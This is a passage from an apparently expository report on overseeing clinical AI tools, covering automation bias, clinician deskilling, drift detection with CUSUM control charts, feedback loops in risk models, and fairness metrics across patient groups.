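A prospective Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and their rate after its removal did not differ significantly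 from their starting rate. The results for the experienced group are compatible with a modest loss of skill, but not easily with one as large as the Polish study suggested. The two studies used different AI products and counted different growths, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

Training may also affect whether clinicians lose skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI detection later did better colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. On this evidence, hospitals should monitor the risk of skill loss by having clinicians do some work unaided and measuring their performance, but they do not yet have reason to withdraw useful tools.

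### The case against vigilance as the main safeguard

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe and that designers should build systems to support it. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) goes further and calls much of clinicians' review of AI output symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval.

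Ben Green makes the argument most fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Of the 41 policy documents Green collected, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 relied on human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that an institution can satisfy the first kind by adding a person who approves everything. The other two require people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments suggest they do badly. Such policies may make matters worse, because they give officials false confidence to adopt a flawed algorithm and let its vendor escape blame.

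The argument transfers only partly to hospitals. Many of Green's examples concern predictions about crime or child neglect, which officials often can't check against anything at the time, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. Chanda's physicians also gained far more from the AI than they lost, even though they accepted some bad advice. But these experiments do undermine the common practice of rating a hazard as very unlikely mainly because the hazard log says "clinician reviews every output". A hospital that relies on this control should know what share of wrong outputs its clinicians catch, or else assume that they miss many.

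### Ways to improve the check

One proposal is that clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Chanda's physicians did this and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Nobody in that study saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether the order helped. Everett and colleagues compared both orders in a randomised trial published in 2026, and *AI Consilium* reports that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. That result concerns overall performance, not resistance to AI errors. The proposal can't be fully applied to the head CT tool, because a scan's place at the top of the worklist reveals that the AI flagged it. The hospital could still hide the highlighted region until the radiologist has recorded a first impression.

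The direct evidence for selective warnings is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

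This result is encouraging for such a cheap intervention. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Researchers also planted the errors. Three other models may easily spot planted errors yet make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, just as the five Stanford networks shared many of the head CT detector's misses.

General training in AI has not been enough. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of it and still scored 14 points lower when given bad advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show how much the training helped. Training on a tool's known failures is more promising. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched a short run of images with many targets and received feedback on each image. They then missed fewer targets when these became rare again. A radiology department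 could do something similar with a weekly set of thin bleeds that the tool had missed. The feedback should not exaggerate readers' misses, because in a mammography experiment this made people too ready to report cancer.

Protected time has less direct support. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* argues, without testing the claim in a trial, that real oversight requires time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Caruso and colleagues do cite an experiment in which forcing people to wait before answering reduced the shift in their criterion. Spending two more minutes on each of the 865 unflagged scans would take a radiologist about 29 hours a month. According to The Regulatory Review, Nicholson Price's short-term proposal is to give clinicians limited and clearly defined oversight duties so that these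 don't crowd out their other work. The hospital might, for example, reserve the extra minutes for patients who take blood thinners.

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed if the two work independently. If the strict radiologist catches 31 of the 55 wrong outputs, adding an equally good colleague who reads every scan without seeing the first report would raise the total to about 45 and roughly double the false alarms, from 9 to 18. In practice, the two would catch fewer errors than this because both would find the same faint bleeds difficult, and fewer still if the colleague saw the tool's answer first. AI can also act as the second reader, as it did through its alerts in the German breast-screening study.

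### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

Rejecting outputs improves the results only if the clinician corrects more of them than they spoil:

share of outputs wrong × hit rate > share of outputs correct × false alarm rate

This assumes that every error matters equally and that rejecting the tool's answer replaces it with the opposite one. The strict radiologist corrects 31 wrong outputs and spoils 9 correct ones. If the vendor improved the tool until only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the same radiologist, with the same hit and false alarm rates, would correct about 6 and spoil about 10. The radiologist with the middle criterion would correct 8 and spoil about 50. Their checking might still be worthwhile if a missed bleed is much worse than a false flag, but it would no longer make the department more accurate.

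Chanda's physicians had already passed this point. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 608 (82.6%) for the physicians who used it. By declining to follow CORA, the physicians kept 31 correct answers but missed 61 they would have gained by following it.

*AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in three randomised trials. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly alone. In their later trial on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat the model alone. Everett and colleagues, who used a customised GPT system, also found that combining physicians with AI brought no automatic advantage. With newer models, AI comes out ahead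 on more tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies of diagnosis, test selection and treatment, including one in which OpenAI's o3 performed best on complex cases.

These results come mainly from written cases, in which someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. A doctor at the bedside may know that the patient is confused, or that the medication list is out of date. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced model, so more practice might improve how well clinicians and AI perform together. Radiologists also catch some of the AI's mistakes, as they did in the German screening programme.

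It would therefore be a mistake to remove clinicians from every decision, or to assume that a decision is safer because a clinician has the final say. An override is most valuable when it is based on information the AI did not have, such as an earlier scan or a conversation with the family. A hospital could ask clinicians for that information whenever they override a tool that has performed well there. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some medical AI as tools that work without constant clinician oversight. Nobody would review each output, so the safety of these tools would depend on checks across many patients.

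### Why override and agreement rates mislead

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a tool, and it is tempting to treat the count as a measure of oversight. Consider two departments with the same tool and 1,000 scans each:

| | Wrong outputs rejected, of 55 | Correct outputs rejected, of 945 | Overrides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 31 | 9 | 40 | 96% |
| Department B | 11 | 29 | 40 | 96% |

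Radiologists in Departments A and B override and agree with the tool at identical rates, but those in Department A remove more than half of its errors, while those in Department B add more errors than they remove.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 40 a month to 20, the vendor may have improved the tool, or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. Productivity targets that reward fast acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues identify as a threat to oversight, could also cause the fall. A rise could mean the tool has deteriorated or a few new doctors distrust it. Even a record of when clinicians changed their minds is ambiguous. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts switched to the AI's side of the diagnostic threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and incorrectly in 38.

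To interpret the rates, a hospital needs a reference standard for a sample of cases that includes both accepted and rejected outputs. If it reviewed only the overrides, it would learn how many of each department's 40 were justified, but not that clinicians had accepted 24 wrong outputs in Department A and 44 in Department B.

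## Tracking performance across patients and over time

If a senior radiologist checks an AI tool's results on a sample of head CTs in March, the hospital learns how often the tool was wrong that month. To find out whether the tool is getting worse, the hospital has to repeat the measurement and judge whether any difference is more than chance. It also has to choose what to measure. Some signals are available within seconds but are weak evidence of whether patients are safe, while the most informative ones can take months.

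### Choosing a signal

| Signal | Example for head CT | Speed | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, slice thickness, image brightness | Seconds to collect, but a shift may take thousands of scans to show | Low once the software is running | Faults inside the AI tool; many input changes are harmless |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged | Days | Low | Lost true flags that new false flags replace |
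| User behaviour | Overrides, time spent on each scan | Days to weeks | Low | Cannot separate a better tool from less careful users |
| Accuracy against a reference standard | Missed bleeds, false flags | Weeks to months | High, because experts must review cases | Errors that the reference standard shares |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, disability, time to surgery | Months | High, because staff must follow patients up | Small effects hidden among many other causes |

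Measures that are easy to collect, such as the flag rate, can look normal while a tool fails. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 scans a month, 100 of which show a bleed. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 20 bleeds a month instead of 10. If it also flags 55 normal scans instead of 45, it still flags 135 scans in total, so the flag rate stays the same.

Accuracy can also stay steady when the patient population changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model looked for 14 abnormalities. Its average AUC (a measure of how well it ranked abnormal X-rays above normal ones) barely moved during the first wave, although the patients had clearly changed. A statistical test on the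 images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay.

This result shows that an average can be a poor guide. In simulations, accuracy for individual abnormalities changed more than the average across all 14. The result doesn't prove that the model became unsafe, since a model can perform well on new patients. Kore and colleagues suggest using checks on the model's inputs and outputs to decide when to run a new accuracy test, which makes sense where diagnoses arrive late or experts are scarce.

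These checks need a lot of data. When the researchers raised the share of male patients, they never detected the change with samples of 500 X-rays, and with samples of 4,000 they detected it only after a 40% increase. Yet they detected an increase of just 5% in patients aged 18 to 35, and they could not explain the difference. The example hospital would need four months to collect 4,000 head CTs.

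### Three kinds of drift

Let x be the input, ŷ the tool's output and y the truth. The three kinds of drift are then:

- *Input drift* is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. A new scanner produces brighter images, or the hospital starts to see older patients.
- *Output drift* is a change in P(ŷ), the mix of outputs. The tool flags 18% of scans instead of 13.5%.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and truth. The same input now points to a different answer.

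Input drift may do no harm, and output drift may only reflect a real increase in bleeds. Concept drift is the hardest to detect because the inputs and outputs may look the same as before. For example, a sepsis predictor may have learned that doctors order a lactate test mainly for very sick patients. If the hospital starts to test everyone, an order no longer indicates that the patient is very sick. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of new clinical guidelines that would change the same patient's diagnosis.

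A change in how common the condition is can also make risk scores misleading. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, and the rate then rises to 20% while septic patients look the same as before. The odds of sepsis rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whom the model scores at 30% now has a real risk of about 49%. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so its AUC doesn't change. Guan and colleagues describe this pattern in seven models for acute kidney injury, which kept their ability to rank patients over nine years while their calibration deteriorated.

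Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The performance test asks whether

performance before − performance now > τ

where τ is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. With enough scans, almost any difference in patients' ages becomes statistically significant, so a data test alone would send staff after harmless changes. But a hospital that measured accuracy only after an input alarm could miss concept drift altogether. It needs some confirmed diagnoses on a regular schedule, even when nothing seems to have changed.

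### An audit with results hidden, then live

The Royal College of Radiologists sets out an audit for a tool that detects pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) on chest X-rays. In the first phase, called shadow mode, the tool analyses each X-ray but clinicians do not see the result, so the radiologists' reports are independent of the tool.

In the simplest version, a reviewer checks the image and report for every X-ray that the tool flagged over a set period to see whether the flag was right. The share of flags that were right is the positive predictive value. The reviewer also checks whether emergency doctors had noted the pneumothorax before the report arrived.

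A fuller version uses language software to search all the reports for pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Staff match the reports with the tool's outputs, and an expert radiologist settles each disagreement. They can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values. They also calculate the *enhanced detection rate*:

additional pneumothoraces found by the tool ÷ all confirmed pneumothoraces

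Suppose experts confirm 60 cases. If the original reports mentioned 56 of them and only the tool found the other four, the rate is 4 ÷ 60, or about 7%. This is the most the tool could have added, because clinicians might not have accepted every correct flag. The calculation excludes any pneumothorax that both the report and the tool missed.

In the second phase, clinicians see the tool's results and staff repeat the audit. Staff compare how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax with and without the tool, and they keep auditing at intervals to check for drift. In the college's example, disagreement between the tool and the reports rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. That rise might prompt staff to review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until they understand the cause.

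The college notes that experts need not settle every disagreement if the aim is only to detect change and the method stays the same. This shortcut is sensible within one phase, but it fails when the tool goes live, because radiologists then see its flags before writing their reports. Agreement between the tool and the reports could rise simply because radiologists copy the tool's mistakes.

The best protection is to have an expert read some scans, including ones where the tool's output and the original report agreed, without seeing either. This is slow. At the example hospital, a random sample of 100 of the month's 865 unflagged scans would have about a 30% chance of containing none of the ten missed bleeds. Most departments would do better to review every disagreement and add a small random sample, which they can build up over several months.

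The automated judge that reads the reports can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends checking for drift by having the judge re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases. It also recommends that clinicians review new cases, because the fixed set cannot show whether the judge is still reliable for current patients.

Hospitals already introduce AI tools in stages. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), which covers six hospitals, describes how the heart-imaging tool CathEF moved from silent evaluation to clinical display and then to monitored use.

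After a software update, staff can detect some changes in a tool's output by running the same scans through the old and new versions, even without knowing the patients' diagnoses. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a department that did this with a tool for measuring lung nodules. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change follow-up. The department could not tell from the comparison which version was right, but the differences were too large to treat the update as routine.

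### Building a control chart

When audits happen every three months, a fault can go undetected for most of that time. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, updates the evidence of a fault after every case. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and manufacturers used it long before hospitals adopted it to monitor surgery.

Suppose the hospital wants to know if its head CT tool has started to flag too many scans. Let p be the expected chance of a flag on a given scan, and R the increase in the odds that the hospital wants to detect. If the odds have risen by a factor of R, the chance of a flag becomes

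p₁ = R·p ÷ (1 − p + R·p)

For each scan, the chart compares how likely the result would be under p₁ and under p. If the tool flags the scan, the ratio is p₁ ÷ p, which simplifies to R ÷ (1 − p + R·p). If it doesn't, the ratio is (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p), or 1 ÷ (1 − p + R·p). Taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum, so each scan contributes

score = y·ln(R) − ln(1 − p + R·p)

where y is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The chart adds each score to the running total S, which it never lets fall below zero:

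new S = max(0, old S + score)

An alarm sounds when S reaches the control limit, h.

At the example hospital, p is 0.135. With R = 2, the chart looks for a rise from 135 to about 238 flags per 1,000 scans. Each flag adds 0.57 and each unflagged scan subtracts 0.13. Starting from zero, five scans might go like this:

| Scan | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | +0.57 | 0.57 |
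| 2 | No flag | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| 3 | No flag | −0.13 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Flag | +0.57 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Flag | +0.57 | 1.45 |

As long as the tool behaves as expected, the average score is −0.033, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the odds of a flag double, the average rises to +0.038 and the total climbs.

Without the reset, a long good period would hide a new fault. After 1,000 normal scans, the total would stand at about −33. If the odds then doubled, the total would take about 860 more scans to return to zero.

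### Delay against false alarms

A low control limit catches faults quickly but produces more false alarms. For the example hospital, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Control limit | Scans between false alarms | Scans to detect doubled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 660 (about three weeks) | 60 (1.8 days) |
| 4 | 2,000 (two months) | 86 (2.6 days) |
| 5 | 5,700 (six months) | 112 (3.4 days) |
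| 6 | 16,000 (16 months) | 138 (4.1 days) |

Each step up in the limit roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds less than a day to the detection delay, so a limit of 5 or 6 would suit this hospital better than 3. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If flags rose from 135 to 180 per 1,000, a chart with a limit of 5 would take about two weeks on average to detect the increase.

Rare events make the choice much harder. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested charts on births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, where 0.60% of first-time mothers had a baby with a low Apgar score, a sign of poor condition after birth. The charts looked for a 50% increase in the odds:

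| Control limit | Births between false alarms | Births to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,730 | 710 |
| 1.5 | 4,420 | 1,300 |

The hospital had almost 2,000 eligible births to first-time mothers in 2005, so even the faster chart would take more than four months to detect the increase. The researchers accepted more false alarms to avoid a longer delay. When they ran the chart on the 2005 records, it raised alarms for this group at the 755th and 1,387th births. They stress that an alarm does not prove that care has deteriorated, and that any investigation should begin by checking the data.

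The hospital also has to chart the right event. If the head CT tool's sensitivity fell to 80%, the number of flags would barely change. A second chart, designed to detect a halving of the odds of a flag, would add 0.07 for each unflagged scan and subtract 0.62 for each flag. Its average score would still be negative, so it would probably take a long time to raise an alarm.

A chart of missed bleeds would work much better. Here y is 1 if the tool missed a confirmed bleed, and p is 0.10. For a rise in the miss rate to 20%, R is 2.25, so each miss adds 0.69 and each detected bleed subtracts 0.12. With a limit of 4.3, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every two years and detect the rise after about 80 bleeds, or three and a half weeks. The monthly threshold of 16 misses has a similar false alarm rate but cannot raise an alarm before the end of the month, so the chart is a modest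 but useful improvement.

### Adjusting for risk

In a *risk-adjusted* chart, the expected chance of a flag, p, varies between patients, and a statistical model estimates it from characteristics such as age. A flag adds 0.64 for a patient with an expected chance of 5% and 0.43 for one with an expected chance of 30%. Without a flag, the scores are −0.05 and −0.26. A week with many high-risk patients should therefore cause fewer false alarms than it would without risk adjustment.

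The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the risk model. If the model includes age but not head injury, a run of trauma patients could look like a fault in the tool. A changing mix of patients can also make a chart unreliable even when its risk model is correct, because the control limit was set for the old mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data. In some of them, a change in the mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms.

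Hospitals should avoid borrowing a control limit from another setting. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) uses simulations to set limits for its own method that keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% over six years. It compares this method with an earlier chart that used a limit of 3.5 to match other literature. At the example hospital, a limit of 3.5 would produce a false alarm about every five weeks.

### FAMOS: monitoring at two NHS trusts

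Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues combined several of these signals in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026. FAMOS is part of a commercial platform from Newton's Tree, which employs some of the researchers. *Federated* means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. To simulate monitoring in use, the researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 stored X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another.

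FAMOS first looked for unusual images. It turned each X-ray into a set of numbers that describe its appearance, then measured how far each one lay from the average. At the first site, 78 X-rays exceeded the threshold for flagging. The researchers report that 90% of the flagged images had a real quality issue, most often a badly positioned patient, which is good evidence that the method can find poor images. However, the number flagged gives little information about drift, because the researchers derived the threshold from the same X-rays in a way that would flag almost 10% of them whatever they looked like.

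For the tools' outputs, FAMOS used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts that allowed for age and sex. Each finding had one chart for a doubling of the odds and another for a halving. The researchers set the limits by simulating 5,000 runs without drift and accepting a false alarm in about 5% of them. Most findings were stable at the first site, but four charts signalled:

| Tool | Too many positive results | Too few positive results |
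|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | Diffuse upper airspace opacity | Aortic arch calcification; unfolded aorta |
| Vendor 2 | Mediastinal mass | None |

Neither vendor updated its model during the study, and nobody established whether any of the four signals reflected a real problem. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If the tools covered 40 findings in total, there would be 80 charts, and about four would signal by chance. A hospital that runs many charts needs to set limits that account for all of them. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that, as results arrive, control the share of alarms that are false.

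The third signal was agreement between readers and the tools. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months and either accepted or rejected the AI output. Agreement did not rise at the first site but increased significantly at the second (P = 0.020), from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, as estimated by the fitted model.

This could be automation bias. The readers at the second site were trainee radiologists who did the reviews alongside clinical duties and on-call work, while most of those at the first were experienced reporting radiographers with dedicated sessions. But the trainees might equally have learned when the tools were right. The study had no reference standard, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. No individual reader crossed the control limits on a separate CUSUM chart.

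The platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late. They lost its input and output results and could not repeat the analysis. In live clinical use, the same deletion could destroy the evidence needed to investigate a patient's injury. The retention period should cover the time it takes to discover faults, which can be much longer than a month.

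FAMOS showed that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring and show results on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. It did not test whether the alarms were right or whether acting on them would have helped patients.

### The Toronto study: retraining after drift

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also tested a response to drift. The study used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Its model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

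The researchers wanted to detect drift before they knew which patients had died. Their system compared the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for a reference group, and tested whether the two distributions differed by more than chance would explain. It detected differences in age, in admissions from nursing homes and between types of hospital. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for clots. After such changes, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

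Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to detect heart damage, without a detectable shift. The pandemic period as a whole also did not differ significantly from earlier data, but a moving 14-day window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months of data can dilute a short, severe change.

The researchers then simulated deployment from March 2019 to August 2020. When the system detected a shift, they retrained the model on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. Retraining worked best with the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long made the model lose older patterns and fit the recent patients too closely.

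The retrained model's reported gain over the unchanged model was 0.44 in AUC (P = 0.007), which is hard to believe. The maximum AUC is 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. In the same study, the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main disease groups reported. The result supports the idea that retraining can help, but a hospital should not expect so large a gain.

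In this study, drift could be detected without patient outcomes, but retraining the model required them. Deaths within two weeks can be counted quickly, but outcomes for a cancer model might take years to collect. Hospitals also usually cannot retrain a product they have bought. Because the study was run on old records, no doctor acted on the model's predictions. In a live hospital, doctors would, and their treatment would change the outcomes used to monitor and retrain the model.

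### When a useful warning looks wrong

Suppose a model warns doctors that a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next two days. It flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 50 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, as would 20 of the 900 unflagged ones. The doctors treat everyone who is flagged, and the treatment prevents 60% of the deteriorations. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without extra treatment | All flagged patients treated |
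|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and stayed well | 50 | 80 |
| Unflagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged and stayed well | 880 | 880 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 50% |

The model's warnings prevented 30 patients from deteriorating, but those warnings were then counted as false alarms, so its measured accuracy fell sharply. A monitoring team might respond to this drop by suspending a useful model.

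The same effect can hide a fault in the model. Suppose the model worsens, so that only 35 of the 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors lose interest and treat only 71 of the 100, chosen roughly at random. About 20 flagged patients still deteriorate, so the measured predictive value stays at 20%.

This problem affects diagnostic tools less because a flag does not change whether a patient already has a bleed. But a flag can affect who gets a careful second look or a follow-up scan. If staff check flagged patients more thoroughly, they will find the tool's false flags and overlook more of its misses.

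One remedy is for the hospital to randomly assign some flagged patients to usual care and track their outcomes. This is ethical only when both options are acceptable, such as when doctors are unsure whether an extra treatment helps. Withholding an effective sepsis treatment just to monitor software would be unethical.

A hospital can also monitor only patients who did not receive the extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when this is valid. The hospital should compare patients with the same predicted risk, as a calibration check does. An overall error rate would mislead, because doctors tend to leave low-risk patients untreated. The comparison also assumes either that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome, or that any bias in who goes untreated stays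 the same over time.

The second assumption is easier to satisfy than it sounds. If doctors always use their bedside impression to pick out the sickest patients, the untreated group will always look healthier than average, but a change in its outcomes can still reveal a fault in the model. The assumption fails if doctors change how they choose patients. Faults also take longer to detect if doctors trust the model too much, because few high-risk patients remain untreated.

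The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery and was not retrained. A version that was repeatedly retrained stayed well calibrated.

A hospital can also give more weight to the untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If only one in five patients of a certain kind goes untreated, that patient counts as five:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of receiving the treatment that the patient actually received

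Weighting each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated estimates what would have happened to the whole group without treatment, provided that the probabilities are right and the records include the reasons for the doctors' choices. The estimate becomes unreliable as that probability approaches zero. If doctors treat 99% of high-risk patients, each untreated one counts as 100, and a single unusual patient can dominate the result. This becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate and doctors follow it more closely.

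### Three monitoring criteria

The choice of measure also affects how quickly a hospital finds a fault. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) compares three criteria for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The model predicts a patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment within five days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor decides whether to book one.

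| Criterion | What must stay true | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average predictive values | Positive and negative predictive values stay above set thresholds | Easy to understand | Can hide a fault in one group |
| 2. Predictive values by group | The same, within groups chosen in advance | Can find a fault confined to one of those groups | Needs more data and a correction for multiple tests |
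| 3. No overconfident predictions | No predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance | Sensitive to small faults | Harder to interpret; an alarm may reflect poor calibration from the start |

Under the third criterion, a model is overconfident when its prediction is further from 50% than the true risk. A model that predicts a 70% risk for patients whose true risk is 55% is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and so is one that predicts 20% when the true risk is 35%.

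The researchers tested each criterion on two kinds of simulated data: observational data, in which doctors closely followed the model's recommendations, and data in which a random process assigned the appointments and favoured the recommendation less strongly. They also tested a naive method that ignored the effect of treatment. Every method used a form of CUSUM chart with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

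After 500 patients, the researchers changed how patients' characteristics were related to readmission. They tried 12 versions of this change, which varied in size, in which patients it affected, and in whether it applied to those with or without an appointment.

The naive method raised alarms fastest when the change affected everyone, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. It was fast in the first case partly because the measured predictive value had already fallen when doctors began to act on the predictions. A hospital that saw only the fast alarms could easily mistake this bias for sensitivity to change.

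Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the third criterion consistently detected the change best. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Which of the other two criteria came second depended on how widespread the fault was and whether the affected patients matched a group chosen in advance.

Randomisation sped up detection when the fault concerned patients with an appointment, because it gave more patients an appointment, but slowed detection when the fault concerned patients without one. For the third criterion, randomised and observational data gave similar results, so Feng and colleagues consider the observational version a reasonable choice for this model. It needs no preliminary study of how doctors assign treatment, and it avoids the unstable weights. But it assumes that the records contain every factor that affected both the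 doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, which nobody can verify from the records alone.

These simulations cover one fairly simple prediction task, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. They are still a strong reason to record what clinicians did after each prediction and why, because a hospital that stores only the risk score and the final outcome cannot tell a failed warning from a successful one.

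## Checking that the system works equally well for different patient groups

A tool can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. Suppose 10 of the example hospital's 100 monthly bleeds are in patients over 85. If the head CT tool flags 84 of the other 90 bleeds but only 6 of these 10, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. The monthly count of missed bleeds would look normal, even though the tool misses 40% of bleeds in patients over 85.

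Errors are only one of the things that can differ between groups:

| What differs | Example for head CT | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The tool misses more bleeds in brains that have shrunk with age | Sensitivity and specificity in each group |
| Calibration | A score of 30% means a 30% risk in men but a 45% risk in women | Predicted and actual bleeds in each group |
| Access | The image-quality check rejects more scans from confused patients, who cannot lie still | Share of each group's scans that get a result |
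| Clinicians' responses | Radiologists dismiss more correct flags in patients with dementia | Overrides of correct flags in each group |
| Benefit | Patients who need an interpreter wait longer for surgery even when the tool flags their scans | Time to treatment in each group |

Patients outside the intended use, such as children, belong in the access row because they get no result. Safeguards can also work unequally across groups. Fang and colleagues found that their five-network monitor performed differently by gender, age and race.

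Researchers often skip these checks. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, cites an audit of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any measure of fairness.

### Three meanings of "equally well"

- *Equal sensitivity*, also called equal opportunity, means that the tool flags the same share of true cases in every group. *Equalised odds* requires equal specificity as well.
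- *Equal predictive value* means that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group.
- *Calibration within groups* means that the scores match the real risks in each group separately.

These generally cannot all hold when the condition is more common in one group. Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate, gives everyone a score of either 10% or 60%, and flags those at 60%. Each group has 1,000 patients (the numbers are invented):

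| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% and flagged | 400, of whom 240 deteriorate | 100, of whom 60 deteriorate |
| Scored 10% and not flagged | 600, of whom 60 deteriorate | 900, of whom 90 deteriorate |
| Prevalence | 30% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 77% | 95% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and flags are correct equally often. Yet the model finds 80% of the deteriorating patients in Group A and only 40% in Group B. To reach 80% in Group B, the hospital would also have to flag about 600 of that group's 900 low-scoring patients. It would then catch 120 of the 150 deteriorating patients, but only 17% of its flags in that group would be correct.

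The general reason is that predictive value depends on prevalence, which is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds of having the condition × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

If a tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in two patient groups, its predictive values can match only if the condition is equally common in both groups, or if the tool never flags a patient who doesn't have the condition. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable unless prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

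A hospital therefore has to choose based on what the tool is for. In triage, the main harm is a missed emergency, while a false flag wastes a few minutes. So equal sensitivity suits the head CT tool, even if radiologists see more false flags in one group than another.

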